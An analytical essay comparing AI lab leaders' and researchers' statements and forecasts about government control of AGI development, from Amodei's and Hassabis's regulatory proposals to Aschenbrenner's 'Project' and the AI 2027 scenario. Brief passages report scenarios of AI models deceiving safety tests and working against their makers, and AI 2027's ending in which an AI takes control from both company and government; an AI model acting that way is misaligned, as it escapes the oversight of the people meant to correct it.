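The word "outright" rules out nationalization, and Amodei's fear of government probably rules out a state-directed consortium. His answer doesn't rule out compelled contracts or a public shareholding, but he mentions neither.

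Less than two minutes later, Amodei criticized people in Silicon Valley for "yo-yoing" from extreme opposition to regulation to a "completely communist" position that the government should "grab it all". He found it "very funny" that they had once said even transparency rules or export controls would destroy innovation, and were now talking about nationalization at "the first real danger". He wanted a moderate approach, which he said Anthropic had always favored.

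He named nobody, so it is hard to check whether the same people held both positions. The remark also helps Anthropic, because it makes the company's proposals look like the reasonable middle between two extremes. But the remark does have a sensible point. A government with no inspectors or testing rules when a dangerous model appears has few options between doing nothing and seizing the lab, and even officials who dislike state control might then choose to seize it.

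In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a longer version that Bloomberg released a week later, Amodei used the same word about making decisions under pressure, calling "yo-yoing" between unconcern and panic "a hallmark of immature decision making". He also hoped the industry would improve as trustworthy companies agreed on standards and the others looked bad if they didn't follow. He seems to credit companies with more power over one another here than he did in February. The two views are compatible if reputation can push a rival into better testing but can't protect anyone from a model that has already gone wrong.

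Amodei offered Anthropic's structure as part of the answer. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that he pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove a majority of the board and, through the board, dismiss him. This does limit a chief executive's power, but it does little to address the concern he raised on *60 Minutes*, because the trustees are also unelected.

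Near the end, Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Amodei said he identified more with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He saw Oppenheimer in some ways as a "failure case", because things would not end well if one person tried to be at the center of everything. He said there had to be "checks and balances everywhere". In 2023 he had also praised Szilard to Patel for keeping his discovery secret and putting it "in the hands of the British Admiralty", and mentioned that Szilard later opposed dropping the bomb. Szilard is an awkward model for someone who wants companies and governments to check each other, because he gave his idea to one government, urged another to develop it, and then could not stop its use.

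On the day the programme came out, Amodei was already asking for more than testing. Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he told ABC News Anthropic proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe technology "in a narrow way". That would put him on the second rung of the ladder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

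Amodei explained the change in an essay that June. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on transparency laws, export controls and data collection because these "felt like all that was possible". Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organizations. His explanation is believable, since he had supported government limits on scaling in 2023 and had said in February that he would ask for more if the evidence grew. In February, though, he had expected the warning to come from biology rather than hacking.

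### The August dispute

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said, "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision, in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use extremely powerful AI. David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast and was formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called it "hubristic".

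Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied at length on X. He agreed that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. He said openly available models would only partly solve the problem, since running them also takes computing power, and he wanted rules that left room for them while dealing with their particular risks. He also said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed down the leading labs and helped their smaller competitors, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

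Sacks later pointed out, correctly, that Amodei had not directly addressed whether he made the remark. But this is weak evidence that he did, because a spokesperson had already denied it and Amodei had rejected the idea behind it. Baker hadn't heard the remark himself, and he gave no names, date or setting. Taken literally, the remark would mean that Anthropic outlasted every airline and supermarket as well as OpenAI. If Amodei did say something similar, he may have been warning about where AI could lead, and people who retold it could easily have turned the warning into an ambition. The evidence is too weak to count the remark as one of his forecasts.

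In the argument over regulation, Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses, and would hold the United States back against China. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei would probably agree that it is too powerful to centralize, since he told Patel in 2023 that he didn't think a single godlike AI would end well. They disagree about whether letting the government stop releases would spread power out, by limiting the labs, or concentrate it in Washington.

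### "Very strange"

*CBS Sunday Morning* broadcast another interview with Amodei on September 13, 2026. He said it had always been very strange that a private company was building AI, and that he was uncomfortable with it (Bolt, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, 2026). According to Bolt, he suggested joint governance rather than control by the government alone. He also said "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) and called on rival labs to accept outside evaluators (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"*, 2026).

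Amodei says he wants joint governance of AI, though a headline about his discomfort with private AI could suggest that he wants the government to take over. He had expressed almost the same discomfort on *60 Minutes* ten months earlier, when he was asking for regulation. Between the two statements, the government blacklisted Anthropic and restricted one of its models. He still wanted to share control with the government, which makes it more likely that he means what he says about joint governance.

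### Why each should check the other

Amodei's statements add up to an argument, although he tends to give it in pieces:

1. Anyone with sole control of very powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else.
2. A company should not have sole control, because nobody elected the people who run it.
3. A government should not have sole control, because it might use AI against its own people, and nobody knows who will be in office next.
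4. A few competing AI companies cannot be relied on to restrain one another.
5. Companies and governments should therefore share control, and each should be able to restrain the other.

The four premises are plausible. Amodei gave Patel the basis for the first in 2023, when he said that if a model could take over the world and obeyed a small group of people, those people could use it to take over the world for themselves. But the premises show only that nobody should have sole control. The conclusion also requires that the company and the government don't join forces, and that each can stop the other.

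Anthropic and the government might well join forces. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for good reasons, and *Inside Anthropic* reports that federal agencies were eager to use it even after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. A model that is too dangerous to release can still be useful to the lab that made it and to the government, so both might prefer to keep it to themselves. That would be uncomfortably close to the arrangement Baker described, even if nobody had planned it.

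A lab also probably can't stop a government, especially one with the power to block releases. A lab makes its money from the models it releases, so officials who can hold one back can ask for something in return. They might want a change in how the model behaves, faster service for the army, or no sales to a certain country. The lab has nothing similar to threaten them with. If Anthropic had to keep officials happy to stay in business, they could control it without owning it, and Amodei would have gradually given the government the control he refuses to hand over all at once.

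Patel makes a related criticism of Anthropic's proposals in an essay. According to Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he worries that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that power-hungry leaders could abuse them. A president who wanted to punish a lab could call almost any capable model a threat to national security.

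Amodei's best reply is that the government can already block a model without a new law, as it did with Fable 5. A law that listed specific dangers, required an outside assessment and let the company appeal to a court could leave officials with less freedom than they have now. This may be what he means by a "narrow" power. A power to block releases also would not let officials order Anthropic to build a surveillance system, just as a drug regulator's power to keep a medicine off the market doesn't let it decide which medicines a company develops. Officials might try to give such an order under the Defense Production Act, but they could try that today.

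The reply is fairly convincing in theory, but it depends on how fast the courts work. Labs now replace their best models every few months. If a company needed half a year to win its appeal, the model it could then release would be outdated, so it might give officials what they wanted rather than appeal. The reply also changes the argument, because the main limits on the government would come from judges, legislators and independent evaluators, and the company would contribute little beyond its right to refuse. Amodei's phrase "checks and balances everywhere" fits this version better than the idea that two powerful parties will restrain each other.

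The power to block releases might also do too little to restrain the labs. Amodei told Chang that Mythos had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic" while the public could not use it. If a government blocks a model's release but the lab keeps using it to build the next one, the lab gets further ahead of everyone else. To prevent that, officials would need a say over training and over how labs use their models internally. They would then be helping to decide what the labs build, which is close to the takeover that Amodei opposes.

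## What do the leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company expect?

In 2017, before he founded xAI, Elon Musk made the bluntest prediction of a government takeover among these leaders. Demis Hassabis has for years described an international project to build AGI, which he wants but doesn't expect. In a paper he co-wrote, Alexandr Wang warned the United States against a Manhattan Project for AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the startup Safe Superintelligence, have said much less on the subject.

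### Hassabis's CERN for AGI

Altman told his staff that Hassabis proposed a CERN for AI about ten years ago, but the earliest clear public version dates from October 2023, as Britain prepared to host a summit on AI safety. Hassabis told the Guardian that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He would then like to see "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety" (excerpt reproduced by OODA Loop), and perhaps one day a counterpart to the IAEA "which actually audits these things".

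That CERN would have studied safety, but by February 2025 Hassabis was proposing a bigger one, "a kind of CERN for AGI", in which countries would work together on the frontier of AGI development. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) quotes the whole plan. An institute like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects and "sort of deal with those", and a body of many countries, "a technical UN", would sit above the institute.

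The plan leaves open whether existing labs would have to join. Its inspectorate would deal with unsafe projects, which implies that some projects would continue outside the joint one. If Google, OpenAI and the Chinese labs could carry on as before, a CERN for AGI would only add one unusually cautious lab. It would be a government takeover only if the member states made the companies hand over the last stages of the work.

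Hassabis came closer to that at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said. He said he had always dreamed that, as AGI approached, the best minds would do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" at an international equivalent of CERN, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) excerpts the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree. Hassabis more or less conceded the point when he said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

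A few months later, Hassabis described the project as a missed opportunity. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that ideally he would have built AGI "in a research facility, perhaps like a CERN", where scientists could criticize one another's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. He said AGI might have arrived ten years later that way. In the meantime, the researchers would have used parts of the work to make specialized tools like AlphaFold, his lab's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, so people wouldn't have had to wait for cures. Hassabis thought chatbots had ended that possibility. Language models worked far better than he had expected, which turned AI into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

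Hassabis would prefer the CERN idea, but his forecasts about international cooperation are gloomy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said it seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and gave climate change as a discouraging example, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He called it "difficult" again that June, in AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), and "very hard with geopolitics as it is today" in remarks Fortune (2026) published in April.

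Hassabis has been much more specific than Altman about what the project would be, and he has repeated the idea to several audiences over more than two years. That is good evidence that he means it. But Wright's objection still applies, because Google DeepMind has not had to give anything up for a wish that depends on every rival agreeing.

### Hassabis on national control

Hassabis doesn't seem to have said directly whether the United States or Britain should run its own AGI project, but his remarks suggest that he would dislike it. In Paris he said that rules for AGI had to be international: "Otherwise you'll get nations competing". At Stanford he said it would be wrong for only a few companies, "or even a few nations", to benefit from the technology. A national project could share its benefits, but it would be hard to start one without encouraging the competition he fears.

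His most detailed proposal, however, starts with the United States. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on July 14, 2026, he asked the country to set up a standards body for the most advanced models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by a federal agency.

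Under the plan, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceptive or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, even if its developer was based abroad or its weights were open. Models below the frontier, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

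The compulsory stage is on the second rung of the ladder, the power to block a release. Amodei wants a similar power, but held by a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft. The essay mentions neither a CERN-style project nor state ownership.

Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This could be the most important part of the plan, because a slowdown would affect what labs train as well as what they release. He doesn't say whether the body could order a slowdown or only bring the labs together to agree on one. Officials would have a good deal of indirect control over AGI development if the body could give orders and the federal government supervised it closely, but the labs would be regulating themselves if it could only bring them together.

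The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body that the labs pay for could ever tell them to stop. Hassabis's answer, given to Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), is a board with a majority of independent members, including leading scientists. That would help, but the body would also need money to hire people who could otherwise work at the labs and to buy large amounts of computing power. A company that threatened to withhold its contribution might have more influence than its board seat suggests. A compulsory fee set by law would reduce this problem.

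The plan also seems to conflict with Hassabis's view that rules work only if most nations accept them. He calls the American body "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* expresses doubt that China would follow an American standards body, and Hassabis offers little reason to think it would, beyond the risk of losing access to the US market. But he may think an imperfect national rule is all that is available. He told Axios that the government's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models in June was "a bit of a wake-up call", and that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

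At Stanford he explained why he thinks the state has to be involved. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting even though all would be better off cooperating. A lab that spends longer making a model safe loses ground to one that doesn't, so goodwill among the leaders isn't enough, and "some form of government involvement" is part of the solution. This is a good argument for a regulator with power over every lab, but it doesn't show that the regulator should build AGI.

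Hassabis accepts governments as customers too. When DeepMind joined Google in 2014, he obtained a pledge that its AI would not be used for military purposes, which Google has since dropped. In April 2025 he defended the change in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), saying that the world had become more dangerous and that "we need to work with governments". Perrigo also said that AGI needs computing power that only a few companies have, which gives Google leverage over Hassabis. He is therefore already used to someone other than the lab's founders controlling the technology.

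He continued the campaign after he stopped running the lab in August 2026. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) describes him as using the move to press for independent oversight. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, isn't known to have commented on government control.

### Wang and "Superintelligence Strategy"

Alexandr Wang's main contribution is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to leading labs and worked for the Pentagon. He joined Meta three months later.

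The authors were responding to plans like the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission proposed in 2024. They imagined the United States gathering its best researchers and a huge stock of chips at a secure site to reach superintelligence first and keep a monopoly on it. They thought such a project would fail.

1. Rivals would see it. A data centre big enough for the project needs a great deal of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, and a program with a large staff is open to spies.
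2. Rivals would fear it whether it succeeded or not. If the United States kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate them. If it lost control, everyone could die.
3. They would have to act early, because a state that waited until the superintelligence was working might no longer be able to resist.
4. They would have ways to act. A rival could begin by spying and quietly corrupting a training run, move on to cyberattacks against the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb it.
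5. The project would therefore bring sabotage and perhaps war before it brought a monopoly. Its supporters wrongly assume that "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

The authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, and they want states to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They also want the United States to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and to compete with China by making more chips and using AI widely in the US economy and armed forces.

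Wang and his co-authors warned that the United States would regret starting a Manhattan Project, but they didn't predict that it would avoid one. They wanted officials to track advanced chips and help labs protect their models from theft, so they weren't against a powerful state. These measures would give the government a lot of information about the industry and some control over it.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. A country that bombed an American data centre would be attacking a nuclear power, so the threat might not be believable, and quiet sabotage might delay a project by only a few months. The first step also reveals less than it seems to, because a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its computers are serving chatbots or training a superintelligence. Much of the progress also comes from better algorithms, which don't appear in satellite images.

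Even if every step holds, the argument is also limited because it concerns attempts to monopolise superintelligence, which a private company could make as easily as a government. China would have little reason to feel safer if Meta, rather than a government, owned the data centre. A government project might look more threatening because it would leave no doubt about the army's intentions, but the difference is one of degree. A state might also take over its labs to slow them down and let foreign inspectors in, which rivals would presumably welcome. The paper therefore gives a reason not to race for dominance, but a much weaker case against government control itself.

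This makes it a little awkward that Wang went to Meta in 2025 to lead its Superintelligence Labs and build the technology that he had said would provoke sabotage if one side seemed about to monopolize it. A rival government that expected to be cut off wouldn't be reassured if he answered that Meta wants to distribute superintelligence widely. He doesn't seem to have publicly discussed a government AGI project again since he changed jobs.

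### Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg appears never to have said whether he expects a government to take over AGI development, but he has often argued against concentrating AI in a few hands. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he worried about an untrustworthy actor, such as a hostile government or a company, getting a much stronger AI than everyone else.

That July, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. He thought closing models wouldn't keep the technology from China, because Chinese spies could steal them. He also wanted America's leading companies to work closely with the US government and its allies, a partnership like the one in Altman's op-ed of the same month. Publishing weights would make a government takeover less useful, because a government could seize the lab and its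 chips but couldn't recall the copies that other people had downloaded.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone their own superintelligence with a future in which someone directs it centrally. He was criticizing other companies, though a state project would be at least as centralized. He also said Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open, so the company no longer promised to publish the weights of its most powerful ones.

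### Musk

On September 4, 2017, Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war. When someone replied that companies were ahead of governments, he answered that governments don't have to follow normal laws and would obtain companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary".

Hardly any other lab leader has forecast a takeover so plainly. The forecast gives no date or country, and "if necessary" allows for gentler methods. Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, so he was talking about what might happen to companies like his own. The threats against Anthropic in 2026 make the prediction look more plausible than it did at the time, although threatening a company with a law falls short of seizing its models by force.

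In a July 2023 online discussion with two members of Congress, Musk said he had warned senior officials in China that a digital superintelligence could end up running the country in place of the Communist Party. He thought the warning had sunk in. If he is right, even a government with no interest in AI safety has a reason to control the labs, because it wants to stay in power.

Musk says he wants something much milder, though. After a closed meeting with US senators in September 2023, he said AI needed "a referee". In February 2023, he had told the World Government Summit in Dubai that AI needed regulation, but also that people should be wary of too much world government, because a single civilization could collapse all at once. He wasn't discussing Hassabis's international project, but this warning is a reason to doubt he would support it, particularly the UN-like layer.

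### Suleyman and Nadella

Mustafa Suleyman wrote most about governments in 2023, when he ran the startup Inflection AI. In *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that AI could weaken nation states and that they needed to regulate it and build their own technical expertise. That autumn he and Eric Schmidt also called for an international panel on AI similar to the one on climate, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

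His essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer in *Foreign Affairs*, *The AI Power Paradox*, is the most relevant to a takeover. They argued that technology companies had so much power over AI that governments should include them in international negotiations about it. This is almost the opposite of a takeover, because companies would negotiate alongside governments. The proposal may be realistic, but it also serves the interests of someone who runs a company.

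Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024. His November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls for AI that stays under human control and serves people, but does not propose that governments build it. He has made no well-known statement predicting or recommending state control of the labs.

The same is true of Satya Nadella. He came closest in two 2025 interviews with Patel. In one, he accepted that countries would want control over the AI and data they depend on, but he was talking about governments as Microsoft's customers. In the other, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would rather look at economic growth. Someone who doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment has less reason to consider who will control it at that point.

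### Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 OpenAI post that mentioned a project set up by major governments as one of two options, and he hasn't publicly developed the idea since. In November 2025 he told Patel that governments and the public would want to do something as AI became more visibly powerful, and that competing labs would cooperate more on safety. He also thought some limit on the power of the strongest superintelligence would help.

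The first remark is a very broad forecast, but it includes a cause that people can check. Sutskever expects attitudes to change when people see what the technology can do, rather than through argument. Consistent with this, the US government acted against Anthropic's models after seeing how well they could hack.

### Do leaders inside large companies talk about takeover less?

A government would find Google DeepMind harder to take over than Anthropic, because DeepMind shares chips, money and managers with a company that also runs a search engine. The head of a lab inside Google or Microsoft can't speak freely about the future of the whole company, and the company's chief executive has shareholders who mostly care about other products.

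Wang and Suleyman offer some support for this, since both wrote at length about states and AI before they joined large companies and have said less about it since. But Wang was writing a policy paper and Suleyman a book, and each might have moved on anyway. Hassabis is evidence against it, because he has worked for Google since 2014 and has said more about an international AGI project than Altman or Amodei. So is Sutskever, who has said very little even though he works at a startup that only pursues superintelligence. Musk doesn't fit either group, because he made his prediction while running Tesla and SpaceX and helping to lead a nonprofit lab.

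Interviewers also ask these leaders different questions. Altman and Amodei were each asked about a government takeover after the Pentagon dispute, while Chang asked Hassabis about a pause at Davos. Nobody seems to have asked Nadella or Zuckerberg about a takeover so directly.

Altman and Amodei have both discussed the possibility of the state taking over their own companies, while Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Nadella don't appear to have done so. This doesn't show that working for a large company makes a leader quieter about government control in general, because the sample is small and two of the leaders in it have changed jobs.

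## Which lab researchers predict a takeover, and by what steps?

Two former OpenAI employees have made the most detailed forecasts. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a scenario in which the White House gains a share in running the leading lab in October 2027. Both expect the labs to come under state direction mainly by agreeing to it. Most of the dates they predicted are still ahead, but neither forecast included the US government's public falling-out with a leading lab in 2026.

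### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He had warned the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied firing him for that. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence. His forecast comes from the chapter *IV. The Project*. By September he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his note on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page (2024). He therefore has money at stake in how AI develops, although it isn't obvious that an investor would gain from a government takeover.

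He expects events to run roughly like this:

1. AI keeps producing shocks. By 2025 or 2026 it beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving, and by 2027 or 2028 it starts to automate software engineering widely.
2. Something frightens people. An AI helps a novice make a bioweapon, for instance, or hacks critical systems by itself.
3. Officials learn how much China has stolen. Aschenbrenner gave the theft its own deadline, which Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes. He thought key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest.
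4. The mood in Washington turns "somber" around 2026 or 2027, and the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
5. The leading labs agree, "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", to merge into a national effort, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.
6. At some point between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site and the project begins.

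Aschenbrenner doubted that a government takeover would look like "literal nationalization", though he didn't rule it out. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, which would be a state-directed consortium, the fifth rung of the ladder. He noted that even this would be unusually private for such a dangerous technology, since American companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He thought companies would be free to develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period, as Boeing did when it drew on its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

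He also wanted allies to join, including Britain because Google DeepMind is there. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Countries outside the alliance would get a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

His main forecast is hard to refute because "some form" of government project could mean almost anything. He also wrote that the national security state would get heavily involved "in one form or another", which is arguably already true in 2026. His more detailed predictions are easier to test. If several labs are still competing at the end of 2028, each choosing what to train and selling its own models, he will have been wrong, even if officials are inspecting all of them.

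### What he argues and what he asserts

Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a forecast, "not normative, but descriptive", though most of the chapter argues that the government should run the project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* more accurately describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

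He argues for government control in some detail. He says that private labs can't keep out a major intelligence service, and that nobody should let an unelected chief executive command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also says that competing labs will be tempted to rush past safety problems, and that only a state can negotiate and enforce limits on other countries. If he is right, a well-informed government would want control. But his forecast also depends on officials reaching the same conclusion in time and managing to act on it. He mostly just asserts that they will, writing that "this is how the men and women in DC will look at it".

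He offers two historical comparisons as evidence for the alarm in Washington. In February 2020 hardly anyone in American government took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress was spending trillions. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began in December 1941. These cases show that a government can be slow and then suddenly do a great deal. But he picked two cases in which the government did eventually act, and in one of them it did not take over the industry. The United States paid private companies for Covid vaccines, and they kept their factories and patents. A similar response to AGI would mean very large government purchases from AI companies, not a takeover.

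He thought the need to prevent theft was enough on its own to make a government project necessary. Protecting a superintelligence from Chinese spies would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, much of which only a state can provide. The labs would therefore need the government's help, but they would not necessarily have to merge, because the government could guard several private companies, as it does with weapons manufacturers.

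Aschenbrenner offers almost no support for his claim that the merger would happen, and he left the details as "a story for another day". His only precedent is the set of safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023, which required very little of them. Shareholders and founders would lose a great deal if their company gave up its independence, and he doesn't explain what would persuade them to accept that.

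He says little to support the date either. Other chapters defend his view of how fast AI will improve, and he assumes that politics will keep up. Yet he calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and expects the government to be very late. A reader could accept everything he says about the technology and still expect the project to happen in 2032 or not at all.

One of his own warnings also counts against his case for trusting the state. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the structures that labs set up to govern themselves failed their first test. But he also warns that a chief executive could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president if AI did the work of soldiers and officials, because fewer people could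 refuse an order. This weakens his preference for government control more than his forecast of it, since officials might want control whether or not anyone could restrain them.

### How *AI 2027* brings a lab under state control

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain, which leads the AI race, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo is the only one of the five authors who has worked at a frontier lab.

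In China the takeover is open. In mid-2026 the country's leader begins to nationalize AI research, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent. In the United States the government never buys or seizes OpenBrain, and gains control largely through a contract:

- In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly buys more of OpenBrain's services.
- In February 2027 the company shows its new model, a very good hacker, to the National Security Council. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalization. The president's advisers from the technology industry say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract.
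- China steals the model soon afterwards, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.
- In May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners and people worried about AI safety lose their jobs or their influence.
- By August the government is wiretapping employees and ordering the company to restrict its internet connections. It also draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.
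- In October an employee leaks evidence that the newest model is working against its makers. The government expands the contract again and creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

Any defense contractor might accept the early steps. In October, officials get a vote on whether the company should keep using its best model. This is the start of soft nationalization, because officials are now helping to decide what the company builds. The sequence is more believable than Aschenbrenner's sudden merger because no single step is dramatic enough to start a political fight over nationalization.

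In the scenario, OpenBrain cooperates because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only body that can stop it. In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland added that the company would want help protecting its models and would not want officials to discover later that it had hidden something powerful. These are better reasons to tell the government a lot than to let it share decisions, which happens in the scenario only after a theft, a leak and a public outcry.

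Lifland also said that the authors thought the broad course of government involvement they described was the most likely one, but knew that many of the details were improbable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. So it's fair to hold them to the general forecast that the government will gradually join the management of the leading lab, but not to details such as the wiretaps.

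The story has two endings after October 2027. In one, the committee votes to keep racing, and the AI eventually takes control from both the company and the government. In the other, the country combines its leading AI projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The authors told Lawfare that this committee includes chief executives and the government, "the president in particular". In Aschenbrenner's account the labs merge at the start of the project, but here they merge only near the end, after a crisis, and only in the ending the authors considered less likely.

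### How the authors changed their dates

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but that it would more probably arrive later, so the title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence than they had. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out. In August 2025 he moved it to the end of 2029, and in January 2026 he moved it to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 over the same nine months.

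The forecasts then got shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point, which would come before AGI, a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In 80,000 Hours' *#253 – AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Kokotajlo put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

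That summer the AI Futures Project also estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted. The project hasn't updated its forecast of the political steps to match, but if they were delayed by the same proportion, the Oversight Committee would arrive between January and November 2028 instead of in October 2027. It announced in the same update that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no slowdown by any government. The newer dates are therefore about the technology, and the 2025 scenario is still the project's only detailed forecast of what the US government will do.

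### The steps so far

The table checks the main steps against events up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Step | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI beats people with PhDs at problem-solving | 2025–26 | Met |
| Aschenbrenner | A frightening demonstration | Before the project | Met, through hacking |
| Aschenbrenner | Key breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Due, but unconfirmed |
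| Aschenbrenner | Washington seriously considers an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly met |
| Aschenbrenner | The labs merge and the project begins | Late 2026–2028 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | China starts merging its AI companies | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon buys more from the leading lab | Late 2026 | Partly met |
| *AI 2027* | The cabinet discusses nationalization | February 2027 | Not yet due |
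| *AI 2027* | China steals the best American model | February 2027 | Not yet due |
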